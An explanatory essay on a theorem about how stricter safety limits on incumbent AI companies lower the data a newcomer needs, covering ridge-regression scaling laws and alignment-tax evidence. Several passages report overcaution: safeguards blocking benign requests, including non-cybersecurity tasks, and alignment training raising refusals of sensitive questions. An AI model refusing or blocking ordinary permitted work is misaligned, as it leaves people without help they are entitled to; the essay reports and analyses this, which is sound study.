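# Safety Requirements and Market Entry in AI: The Model of Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt

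## The question: can a newcomer catch a company with more data?

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) asked how much data a new AI company needs for its model to perform as well as an established company's. They found that the new company can need much less data than the established company has if the established company must meet a stricter safety standard and improving safety reduces performance. In some cases, a finite amount of data is enough even if the established company has infinite data.

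The result is a theorem about a simplified market with two companies, one already in the market (the incumbent) and one trying to enter it (the entrant). Both fit ridge regression, a fairly simple statistical model that stands in for the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. The proof covers only this market, so its relevance to OpenAI or Google depends on whether its premises hold for them.

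Meena Jagadeesan was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, when she, Michael I. Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2024. Jordan and Steinhardt were her advisers, according to her biography on the conference platform Underline. Her thesis, Jagadeesan (2025), *Steering Machine Learning Ecosystems of Interacting Agents*, also covers the incentives of competing AI companies. In October 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a revised version of the paper. *Safety versus performance*, by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), keeps the five main theorems, states their assumptions about the market more fully and tones down two claims. It changes the claim that entry by less safe companies "leads to a race to the bottom for safety" to "may lead to" one. In the preprint,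 the finding that a newcomer can manage with significantly less data "applies" beyond the simplest case; in the journal version, it does so "in many cases".

### Barriers to entry and the data advantage

A barrier to entry is, roughly, a cost or handicap that new companies must overcome and established companies do not face. Economists have argued over the exact definition since the 1950s. In 1956, Joe Bain said a barrier existed when established sellers could keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new companies. In 1968, George Stigler counted only costs that new companies must bear and established ones need not.

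Whether the need for data counts as a barrier to entry depends on the definition. In Stigler's sense, it is a barrier if the incumbent's users supplied the data for free, but not if the incumbent paid the same price per data point that the entrant would pay today, however large the total bill. Jagadeesan and colleagues avoid this dispute by measuring the market-entry threshold, the smallest dataset with which the entrant performs at least as well as the incumbent while meeting its own safety limit.

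The usual argument that AI has high barriers to entry rests on a feedback loop. A company with many users earns revenue and can record how they use its product. It spends the revenue on computing power, staff and more data, and uses the records as training data too. This lets it train a better model, which attracts more users. A newcomer starts with few users, so it has little revenue and few records, trains a worse model, attracts hardly anyone and falls further behind with each round.

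Jagadeesan and colleagues cite *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) for this worry. A foundation model is a large model that a company trains once, at great expense, and then adapts to many uses; language models are the best-known kind. Vipra and Korinek focus mainly on cost. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question with it costs very little. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the number of users rises, and a newcomer must reach a similar scale or accept a higher cost per answer. It must also hire engineers away from the leaders, usually at a premium, and find data to rival the searches, emails and videos that the large technology companies already hold.

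Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several can. This was a reply of sorts to a leaked memo of May 2023, in which a Google engineer had claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI was protected by significant barriers to entry. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition in the market for models behind the frontier.

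A company with more users can collect more data and use it to build better models. OpenAI said it might use ChatGPT conversations this way, but Vipra and Korinek judged such effects "relatively minor" beside the economies of scale. So even in the account that Jagadeesan and colleagues take as their starting point, the cost of training is the main barrier to newcomers, and user data is only a small one.

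Fourteen months later, the two economists described a different market. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 laboratories that had models better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place on a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. These facts suggest that the barriers to entry were not insurmountable, at least for a newcomer with a very rich backer.

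Korinek and Vipra still worried about concentration. Many digital platforms of the early 2000s also went through years of fierce, unprofitable competition before one or two survivors took the market. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, and as training gets more expensive, a market of a given size has room for fewer companies. The market was growing too, and they did not claim to know whether it or the cost of training would grow faster. They also described a feedback loop that doesn't depend on users, in which a laboratory with better internal models can use them to build the next generation sooner and so extend its lead.

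They had become, if anything, more sceptical about user data, writing that it "is not the main source of quality gains". They cited the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the company that is behind, if the returns to additional data shrink fast enough. Researchers can measure how fast those returns shrink.

### Loss, regression and scaling laws

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Each example typically pairs an input, such as a question, with a label, which is the output the company wants, such as a good answer. In the market that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe, companies start with only the inputs and choose how to label them.

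A loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. The paper uses a common measure, the average squared gap. If a model returns 3 where the best output is 5, and 7 where the best output is 8, the squared gaps are 4 and 1 and the loss is 2.5. The loss that matters is the one on new inputs of the kind users will send, since a model can do very well on its training data by more or less memorising it. The paper has two such losses, one for performance and one for safety, because the best output for performance may not be the best for safety.

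Linear regression, one of the oldest ways to learn from examples, predicts an output as a weighted sum of the input's features. For example, it might predict a flat's price by adding a fixed amount per square metre and a fixed amount per room. Fitting the model means finding the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the average squared difference between predicted and actual outputs in the training data. This works well with two features and a thousand flats. But with a million features, infinitely many combinations of coefficients match the training data perfectly, and many of them predict the price of a new flat badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

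Ridge regression limits the damage by charging for large coefficients. It minimises

average squared gap + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients),

where λ, the Greek letter lambda, sets the size of the charge. Take the smallest possible case, with a single training example (input 1, output 2) and a single coefficient b. The best b is then the one that minimises (2 − b)² + λb², which works out at 2/(1 + λ). With no penalty b is 2 and the fit is exact. With λ = 0.25 it is 1.6, and with λ = 1 it is 1. The penalty makes the fit to the training data worse on purpose, so that the peculiarities of a few examples have less influence on the rule. This matters in the paper because companies label some of their data for safety, and a model that follows those labels too closely loses performance.

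Linear regression, a method for pricing flats, can represent a language model here because the two improve similarly with more data. Researchers have found that a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, a regularity known as a scaling law. Linear regression with very many features follows the same kind of law. This correspondence holds for models with one objective. Jagadeesan and colleagues left to future work whether it also holds when a company trains for performance and safety together.

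In its simplest form the law is

loss = constant × N^(−ν),

where N is the number of training data points and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the scaling exponent. Jagadeesan and colleagues use ν = 0.34 as a realistic value for language models, citing Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). To halve the loss at that exponent, a company must multiply its data by 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7. Halving it again takes another factor of 7.7, which makes 59 in all. A tenth of the original loss takes about 870 times the data.

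These steeply diminishing returns help a newcomer somewhat. A company with ten times as much data as its rival has a loss 46 percent as large, rather than the 10 percent it would be if loss were inversely proportional to data. But if only performance counts and both companies learn equally well from their data, the newcomer still needs as many data points as the incumbent. An incumbent with infinite data has zero loss, so no finite dataset is enough to match it.

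### The premise that the authors reject

All of this assumes that users choose whichever model performs best. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt identify this as the assumption to drop in the slides for a talk, also titled *Safety vs. Performance*. A company can get into serious trouble even with a model that performs very well if the model threatens users, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023, or gives out dangerous information. The researchers call the result reputational damage and treat it as something a company must avoid to compete at all.

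Their own argument rests on four premises:

1. Incumbents face stricter safety scrutiny than entrants, from regulators and from the public.
2. Meeting a stricter safety standard costs performance.
3. Users choose the best performer among the models whose makers have avoided reputational damage.
4. Data is what the entrant lacks.

The argument needs all of these assumptions. If the entrant and the incumbent faced equal scrutiny, the entrant would have no advantage. If safety did not reduce performance, the incumbent could satisfy its critics and still offer the better model. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt think safety does reduce performance because developers often train for conflicting goals. A model trained to be careful may hedge so much that it becomes less useful, a loss that researchers call the "alignment tax", and when a user asks for dangerous information, a model cannot be both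 helpful and harmless.

In the journal version of their paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues state that users are all alike, that they care only about performance once a company has met its safety limit, and that companies cannot compete on price. Users in this market therefore don't pay extra for a model that is safer than it has to be. Real users were already choosing on more than performance in 2024. In head-to-head comparisons that Korinek and Vipra reported, people preferred the answers of OpenAI's best model to those of Google's only about 55 percent of the time, yet OpenAI was far ahead in users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra attributed that lead to OpenAI having been first. Given this evidence, an entrant that only matches the incumbent's performance might still wait a long time for customers.

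The premise about data fits the economists' account least well. They treat computing power as the largest input and as partly interchangeable with data, since a company can use computing power to generate synthetic training data. An entrant that needs fewer data points also needs somewhat less computing power for training. But if it is several hundred million dollars short, a lower data requirement solves only part of its problem.

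If all four premises hold, the incumbent has to label part of its dataset with safe outputs that are not the best-performing ones. More data will not undo the effect of those labels, because the same share of the new data needs them too. The incumbent's performance loss therefore stops falling at some level above zero. The entrant faces a looser safety limit, so it can label more of its data for performance. To catch up, it only has to reduce its loss to the level where the incumbent's stops falling.

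## The model, and the case of an incumbent with unlimited data

Jagadeesan and colleagues treat each user request as an input x, a list of P numbers called features. Two lists of coefficients, β₁ and β₂ (beta), determine the right answers. Multiplying each feature by its coefficient in β₁ and adding up the results gives the output that is best for performance, ⟨β₁, x⟩. The same sum with β₂ gives the output that is best for safety, ⟨β₂, x⟩. A company's fitted model is a third list of coefficients, β, and it has two losses:

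performance loss = average of (⟨β₁, x⟩ − ⟨β, x⟩)²

safety loss = average of (⟨β₂, x⟩ − ⟨β, x⟩)²

Both averages run over the inputs that users send.

Each company starts with N unlabeled inputs of the same kind. It chooses the performance share α (alpha) and the ridge penalty λ to minimize its performance loss while keeping its safety loss at or below its safety limit τ (tau). It labels a randomly selected fraction α of its inputs with performance-optimal outputs and the rest with safety-optimal outputs. The incumbent's limit, τ_I, is lower, and so stricter, than the entrant's, τ_E.

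The market-entry threshold N_E* (Definition 1 in the paper) is the smallest whole number N_E for which the entrant's performance loss is no higher than the incumbent's when both companies choose α and λ in this way.

The paper also assumes that even the incumbent's limit lets a company label at least half its data for performance, so α always lies between 0.5 and 1. The theorems therefore don't cover an incumbent that has to label most of its training data for safety.

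Jagadeesan and colleagues make two simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable. In the main text, safety loss depends on α alone, because they compute it as if every company had unlimited data and no ridge penalty. A start-up with a hundred data points is therefore treated as exactly as safe as a large company with the same α. An appendix drops this simplification, and the result for an incumbent with unlimited data still holds. Performance loss does depend on N, and also on which data points a company draws, so the researchers replace it with a formula that it approaches as the numbers of data points and features grow. Strictly speaking, their theorems are about this formula, and they do not bound its error.

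The remaining assumptions produce the scaling law. Features are ranked from most to least variable across inputs. The i-th feature has variance i^(−1−γ), and the square of its coefficient averages i^(−δ) in both targets, where γ (gamma) and δ (delta) are positive numbers. The product of its coefficients in the two targets averages ρ × i^(−δ), which defines the correlation ρ (rho). There are infinitely many features, but later ones matter less. The faster their importance falls, the less data a company needs to learn the earlier ones, and the higher the scaling exponent, ν = min(2(1 + γ), δ + γ).

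### The loss that no data removes

With unlimited data and no penalty, the fitted model is the weighted average of the two targets, αβ₁ + (1 − α)β₂. Suppose that for some request the best output for performance is 10 and the best for safety is 6, and that the company labels three quarters of its data for performance. Its model returns 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. That output is 1 away from the performance target, a quarter of the distance between the targets, and 3 away from the safety target, three quarters of the distance. The proportions are the same for every request, so

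performance loss = (1 − α)² L*

safety loss = α² L*

where L* is the average squared gap between the two targets. It works out at 2(1 − ρ) times a sum that depends only on γ and δ, so it shrinks towards zero as the correlation approaches 1.

The incumbent wants α as high as its limit allows. Setting α²L* equal to τ_I gives α = √(τ_I / L*), and the incumbent is left with

performance loss = (√L* − √τ_I)².

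The amount of data does not appear in this expression. The only way to lower the loss is to raise α, which would break the safety limit. A ridge penalty doesn't help either, since Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with any penalty the loss is at least (1 − α)²L*. (The proof sketch in the body leaves out the square, but the appendix includes it.) If τ_I is at least L*, the limit has no effect, so the incumbent labels everything for performance and has zero loss.

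### How much data the entrant needs

Theorem 1 covers the simplest case, in which the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit. The entrant labels all its data for performance, and its loss falls in proportion to N^(−ν). It catches up when N^(−ν) equals the incumbent's loss, which gives

N_E* ≈ (√L* − √τ_I)^(−2/ν).

This is a finite number whenever the safety limit binds and the targets are not identical. Take L* = 1 and the exponent for language models, ν = 0.34, and set all other constants to 1:

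| Incumbent's safety limit τ_I | Performance share α | Incumbent's performance loss | Market-entry threshold N_E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.01 | about 760,000 |
| 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | about 3,500 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 59 |

The limit of 0.25 is the strictest that the model allows when L* is 1. The theorem holds only up to a constant factor, so the true thresholds could be a hundred times higher or lower, and only the pattern matters here. As the limit tightens from 0.81 to 0.25, the incumbent's loss rises 25-fold and the threshold falls about 13,000-fold. A looser limit of 0.98 requires the incumbent to label just 1 percent of its data for safety. The threshold is then about 560 billion data points, which is finite but too high to help a start-up much.

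A looser limit raises the threshold because the incumbent can label more data for performance, which lowers the loss that the entrant must match. Closer agreement between the targets has a similar effect. Halving 1 − ρ while keeping the limit at 0.25 lowers L* to 0.5. The incumbent can then raise α from 0.5 to 0.71, and each safety label reduces its performance less because the safe output is closer to the best one. Its loss drops from 0.25 to 0.043, and the threshold rises from 59 to about 10,500. If L* falls to 0.25, the limit stops binding and no finite dataset is enough for the entrant to match the incumbent.

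A higher scaling exponent ν helps only the entrant, since the incumbent already gets all it can from data. Raising ν from 0.34 to 0.5 would lower the threshold for a limit of 0.81 from 760,000 to 10,000.

### What safety training costs current models

The entrant's advantage depends on L*, and therefore on the premise that the safest output and the best-performing output differ. Jagadeesan and colleagues take the idea of an alignment tax from a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a language model to follow instructions, and the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness from a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a later study by Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering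 questions.

That survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes that the tax exists. *SAVeR²* (2026) more usefully defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not drop, so that whether a tax exists can be measured.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training can greatly reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. When the responses were short, flat refusals, the share of harmful test questions that received harmful answers fell from 60.4 to 0.8 percent, but average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science also fell, from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. That was below the 40.8 percent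 scored by the model from which s1.1-32B was built, before any training in reasoning. When the examples included long chains of reasoning, accuracy fell by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the harmful test questions.

These results look much like the theorem's trade-off, in which a developer loses a little performance for some safety and much more for a lot of safety. Two other models in the same study fit it less well. After training on the long chains of reasoning, one of them, a version of DeepSeek's R1, lost only 1 point on the science test, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and became slightly more harmful, which is a result of bad training rather than a trade-off.

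Math tests are also poorly suited to revealing a conflict between safety and performance, because the safest answer to an algebra problem is presumably the correct one. If a model gets worse at algebra after learning to refuse dangerous requests, safety did not require that loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes the tax as a model losing old skills while it learns a new one. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) does the same. It presents a training method that restricts safety updates to directions that preserve the model's general abilities, and includes a proof that they do.

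If forgetting causes most of the tax, better training should remove most of it, and several results suggest that it can. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), training on examples of safe answers made reasoning worse, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, improved both safety and reasoning. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic alignment data to the data a model first trains on had only a marginal effect on general abilities. In the theorem, a company mixes both kinds of label from the start, so this method is closer to the theorem's set-up than the experiments of Huang and colleagues, who added safety data only at the end. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming an unavoidable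 loss.

Refusals are harder to get rid of. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on questions about culture and found that alignment training made them refuse more of the sensitive ones. The answers they still gave did not get less accurate. On the most sensitive questions, their average score was 0.48 for models without alignment training and 0.66 for models with the full course of it. Some of that gain may come from learning to follow instructions, which has little to do with safety. Among 17 models of known size, size did not predict the increase in refusals.

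A refusal still counts as a loss of performance if the user wanted an answer. But it affects only the refused request, whereas in the theorem the safety labels shift the output for every request. This happens because companies in the regression model choose at random which inputs to label for safety, and a linear rule can only average the two sets of labels. A real developer can write refusals for questions about nerve gas and the best possible answers for questions about algebra, and a large language model can learn both.

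The threshold depends heavily on how often the targets disagree. If they disagree on only 1 request in 100, by as much as they did on average in the example above, L* is 0.01 instead of 1. The strictest limit that the model allows then leaves the incumbent with a loss of 0.0025, and the threshold rises from 59 data points to about 45 million. The theorem still holds, but its practical importance depends on how many requests involve a conflict between safety and performance, which none of these studies measured.

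Jagadeesan and colleagues describe a case in which the entrant's advantage disappears. The safety objective might be for a model to perform well for every group of people, as when a speech recogniser transcribes every accent accurately. If a single model can do this without any error, an incumbent with unlimited data will find it, satisfy its critics and keep all its users. L* in the theorem is then zero, and no finite dataset lets the entrant catch up. The researchers expect their conclusion to hold for some other objectives that do not fit the regression, such as privacy, but they do not prove it.

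### Safeguards outside the training data

A company can also restrict what a model does for users without changing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products that share one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

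Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the first such pair in June, explains how the safeguards worked. When a request touched on certain topics, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered it instead of Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and some of the requests were harmless. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 when the safeguards were not triggered.

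So an incumbent can train for performance, add safeguards afterwards and lose performance on only a minority of requests. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cited Anthropic's figures for the next pair, released in September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap alone would be weak evidence of a loss, but Anthropic attributed it to the tasks on which the cybersecurity safeguards intervened. As paddo pointed out, the tasks were in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof, not cybersecurity.

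The gap measures only part of the performance lost to safety. Mythos 5.1 also refuses some requests without any outside safeguard, and comparing two products built on the same model cannot show how much performance was lost by training that model to refuse.

A company can reduce its losses from wrongly blocked requests without becoming less safe. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models warns that the safeguards will still block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution".

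The theorem gives a rough estimate of how this affects an entrant. If an incumbent's main model has no performance loss, and its safeguards pass 5 percent of requests to a weaker model with a loss of 0.2, its average loss is 0.01. That is the same as under a limit of 0.81 in the earlier example, and the entrant needs about 760,000 data points. If the incumbent then cuts the diverted requests by 85 percent, its loss falls to 0.0015 and the entrant needs about 200 million. The entrant can still catch up with finite data, but it needs more each time the incumbent improves its safeguards in this way. The incumbent can also lift many of the safeguards for customers who qualify for a product like Mythos. The theorem doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that each company has one model and one safety limit for all its users.

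## Limited data and a safety limit for the newcomer

Theorem 1 assumes that the incumbent has unlimited data and that the entrant can ignore safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues drop these assumptions one at a time. In Theorem 4 the incumbent has a finite dataset, and in Theorem 5 the entrant has a safety limit of its own. Both theorems depend on how fast a company's performance loss falls with more data when some of its labels are for safety. The ordinary scaling law doesn't cover this case because it describes training on one kind of label.

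### Why mixed labels slow learning

In the earlier example, the best output for a request is 10 and the safest is 6. If a company labels nine tenths of its data for performance and the rest for safety, a model that averages the two kinds of label returns 9.6, and its squared gap from the best output is 0.16. A model that follows every label closely returns 10 nine times out of ten and 6 the tenth time, so its average squared gap is 1.6, ten times as large. The safety labels affect the model like random errors in the data.

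The ridge penalty λ prevents this copying, but at a price. It suppresses features that vary little across inputs, so in effect the model learns only the k most variable features, where k is λ^(−1/(1+γ)). A weaker penalty means a larger k, though k can't exceed the number of data points N. Written in terms of k, Theorem 7 gives the performance loss, up to a constant factor, as the sum of three errors:

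finite-data error = k^(−ν)

mixture error = (1 − α)² (1 − ρ)

overfitting error = (1 − α) (1 − ρ) × k/N

The finite-data error comes from features the model has not learned. The mixture error is the loss that remains even with unlimited data. The overfitting error comes from following individual safety labels and grows with the number of features the model fits per data point.

Weakening the penalty therefore reduces the finite-data error and increases the overfitting error. Here are the errors for a company with a million data points, α = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and ν = 0.34, with all constants set to 1:

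| Features learned (k) | Finite-data error | Overfitting error | Mixture error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (strong penalty) | 0.044 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| 281,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 1,000,000 (almost no penalty) | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.064 |

In the middle row, the penalty makes the finite-data and overfitting errors equal. The total is lowest at about 126,000 features, but it is only 10 percent lower than in the middle row, and the theorem ignores constant factors anyway.

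If a company uses only performance labels, the mixture and overfitting errors are zero. The company can then leave out the penalty, learn as many features as it has data points and get the ordinary scaling law, N^(−ν). Earlier work on regression with mixed data, which Jagadeesan and colleagues cite, assumed that all features vary equally and did not tune the penalty to the amount of data, so it could not show how the best penalty changes the scaling law.

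### The scaling law for two kinds of label

Theorem 2 gives the loss when a company chooses the best penalty for its dataset. The exponent depends on the size of the dataset:

| Dataset | Where the range ends | Loss falls as | Exponent if ν = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | N = [(1 − α)(1 − ρ)]^(−1/ν) | N^(−ν) | 0.34 |
| Medium | N = (1 − α)^(−(2+ν)/ν) (1 − ρ)^(−1/ν) | N^(−ν/(ν+1)) | about 0.25 |
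| Large | no end | constant | 0 |

When the company's dataset is small, its finite-data error outweighs everything else in its loss. As the dataset grows, the loss at first falls as it would if every label were for performance, so the safety labels do no noticeable harm.

With a medium dataset, the company can learn only about 5.6 times as many features each time its data grows tenfold, because learning more would mean copying too many safety labels. Halving the loss takes about 15 times as much data, compared with 7.7 times for a small dataset. With a large dataset, the mixture error dominates, and more data can reduce the loss by at most a constant factor.

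Theorem 3 concerns a company's excess loss, which is its loss minus the loss it would have with unlimited data and the same labels. For small and medium datasets, the excess loss follows the same law as the loss. For large datasets, it keeps falling towards zero, though perhaps more slowly. The theorem applies only when the company labels at least three quarters of its data for performance.

### When the incumbent's data is finite

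An entrant without a safety limit labels all its data for performance, so its loss is N_E^(−ν). Theorem 4 gives the market-entry threshold, which is the N_E at which this loss equals the incumbent's. As the incumbent's dataset grows, the threshold rises first in proportion to N_I, then as N_I to the power 1/(ν + 1), or about 0.75, and finally levels off.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5, the incumbent's safety limit lets it label 90 percent of its data for performance, ν is 0.34, L* is 1 − ρ, and all other constants are 1. The thresholds are then:

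| Incumbent's data N_I | Market-entry threshold N_E* | Share of N_I |
|---|---|---|
| up to 6,700 | about the same as N_I | 100% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 281,000 | 28% |
| 10 million | 1.6 million | 16% |
| 59 million | 5.9 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 5.9 million | 0.6% |

The table of errors also listed 281,000 as the number of features an incumbent with a million data points can learn. Because the entrant has no safety labels to guard against, it can learn as many features with 281,000 data points as the incumbent can with a million.

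An entrant has no advantage over a small incumbent, however strict the incumbent's safety limit is within the range the model allows. The advantage appears once the incumbent has enough data for the safety labels to matter, and becomes very large only when the incumbent's loss has almost stopped falling.

Jagadeesan and colleagues call the range in which the threshold grows as the power 0.75 "somewhat restricted" because the ratio of its upper end to its lower end is bounded. In the example, the range runs from 6,700 to 59 million, a factor of about 8,700. If the incumbent had to label half its data for safety, the factor would be only 15. The saving in this range is also bounded. By the theorem's formulas, the entrant always needs at least a fraction 1 − α of the incumbent's data, which is a tenth in the example.

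When the incumbent's safety burden is light, the entrant gains an advantage only after the incumbent has collected a very large amount of data. If the incumbent labels 1 percent of its data for safety, the threshold equals N_I until the incumbent has about 5.9 million data points, and it keeps rising until the incumbent has about 450 trillion. These are data points in a regression with arbitrary constants, so they can't be converted into words or documents. Still, an incumbent with few safety labels may never collect enough data for its loss to stop falling.

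### When the entrant has a safety limit too

In Theorem 5, the incumbent again has unlimited data, but the entrant now has a safety limit too. The entrant has its own safety labels, so its loss also stops falling at a level above zero. If its limit is strictly looser than the incumbent's, that level is lower than the incumbent's by a gap D. To catch up, the entrant has to reduce its excess loss above that level to D. A finite amount of data is always enough, but the amount needed grows steeply as D shrinks. At ν = 0.34 it grows first as D^(−2.94) and then, once D is smaller than (1 − α_E)(1 − ρ) in the example, as D^(−3.94). With the entrant's own limit held fixed, halving D multiplies the data needed by 7.7 in the first case and by 15 in the second.

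In the same example the incumbent's safety limit is 0.405. The entrant's need for data depends on its own limit as follows:

| Entrant's safety limit | Share labelled for safety | Gap D | Market-entry threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or looser | none | 0.005 | 5.9 million |
| 0.490 | 1% | 0.00495 | 6.1 million |
| 0.451 | 5% | 0.00375 | 91 million |
| 0.414 | 9% | 0.00095 | 37 billion |
| 0.405 (same as the incumbent's) | 10% | 0 | no finite number |

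An entrant that has to add safety labels to 1 percent of its data is hardly worse off than one with no limit. But if its limit is only 2 percent looser than the incumbent's, it needs more than 6,000 times as much data as it would with no limit. So although entry in the model takes finite data "whenever" the entrant's limit is looser, the amount is still enormous when the limit is only slightly looser.

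The definitions that Jagadeesan and colleagues use rule out their suggestion that, for language models, the exponent could rise beyond 3.94 to something "potentially even larger" as D shrinks further. The steeper range exists only if δ, the rate at which the coefficients of less important features shrink, is above 1. The scaling exponent ν is the smaller of 2(1 + γ) and δ + γ. Since γ is positive, 2(1 + γ) is above 2, so a ν of 0.34 must equal δ + γ, and δ must be below 0.34. The curves the paper plots for different correlations use δ = 2.5, which implies a scaling exponent above 2, far from any estimate for language models.

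### Which scaling exponent fits language models?

The value 0.34 comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / (number of parameters)^0.34 + 410.7 / (number of training tokens)^0.28.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it processes. So 0.34 is the exponent for model size, and ν, the exponent for data, is 0.28 in this formula.

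Later work moved the data exponent back up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new exponents were 0.366 for data, with a standard error of 0.02, and 0.348 for model size. The original researchers confirmed that their fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early.

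The choice of exponent changes the results in the running example, in which the incumbent labels 10 percent of its data for safety:

| Scaling exponent ν | Exponent for a medium dataset | Threshold at N_I = 1 million | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (original fit, data) | 0.22 | 506,000 | 165 million |
| 0.34 (used in the paper) | 0.25 | 281,000 | 5.9 million |
| 0.366 (corrected fit, data) | 0.27 | 222,000 | 2.0 million |

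The paper's value is closer than 0.28 to the corrected data exponent, so using the exponent for model size did little harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also treats the two exponents as roughly equal in practice when it derives the best ratio of data to parameters. The exponent for a medium dataset barely changes either. The highest threshold, however, varies more than 80-fold across the table. Even a change of one standard error in the corrected fit moves it to 4.5 million or 0.9 million.

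More recent research gives no reason to expect a precise value soon. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the benefit of additional data shrinks across 404 training runs. Their slope of about −1.3 implies a data exponent of about 0.3. They also found that model size and data interact: increasing both together reduces the loss more than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts. The theorems assume infinitely many features and so leave out model size. If the interaction holds, an entrant that can afford only a small model will gain less from its data than the theorems predict.

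Even with good data, scaling laws that fit about equally well can give very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative fits to four sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. They found fits that matched the runs at least as well as the standard method's fit, but whose estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss at a much larger scale differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arises because the standard method doesn't find the best fit, but some would remain if it did. The thresholds in the tables are therefore useful for comparing cases within the model, but much less useful as forecasts.

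### Limits of the proofs and the missing experiment

The formula used in place of the performance loss comes from random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers. The Marčenko–Pastur law lets one replace the random features of a particular dataset with fixed averages. The error of this replacement has no proven bound, so the theorems guarantee nothing about the actual loss of a company with, say, 10,000 data points.

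The derivation also requires the squared coefficients of each target to have a finite sum. On average the i-th squared coefficient is i^(−δ), so the sum is infinite unless δ is above 1. The value of ν for language models implies that δ is below 0.34, so the case that interests the researchers most does not meet this requirement. This too is a deduction from the formulas. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, citing work by Wei and colleagues (2022) that found unbounded sums in several real-world settings. They suspect that a "local" version of the Marčenko–Pastur law would let them relax the requirement, but they leave the proof to others.

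In Appendix E, safety depends on the dataset and the penalty as well as the labels. Theorem 1 still holds in full, but for Theorems 4 and 5 the appendix proves only upper bounds, and only when δ is at most 1, which is the relevant case for language models.

These bounds preserve the main findings. An entrant without a limit still needs a shrinking fraction of a large incumbent's data, and an entrant with a looser limit still needs only a finite amount. But the guarantees are much weaker. In the running example, again with constants set to 1, the highest threshold rises from 5.9 million to about 560 million. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect that some of this increase comes from a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage for the entrant.

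A more serious problem for a start-up appears in a footnote in the appendix. If safety depends on data, a company with too little data may have no choice of labels and penalty that meets its safety limit, because a model can be unsafe when it has learned too little. In the running example, a model that returns zero for every request has a safety loss equal to L*, which is too high for any limit that forces a company to use safety labels. A newcomer with such a limit must therefore collect a minimum amount of data before it can enter, however poor the incumbent's performance is. The main version of Theorem 5 leaves out this barrier.

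Jagadeesan and colleagues left to future work the question of whether language models follow the mixed-label scaling laws. Their evidence for using regression as a stand-in comes from single-objective training, so it can't show whether the exponent falls when a developer adds safety labels.

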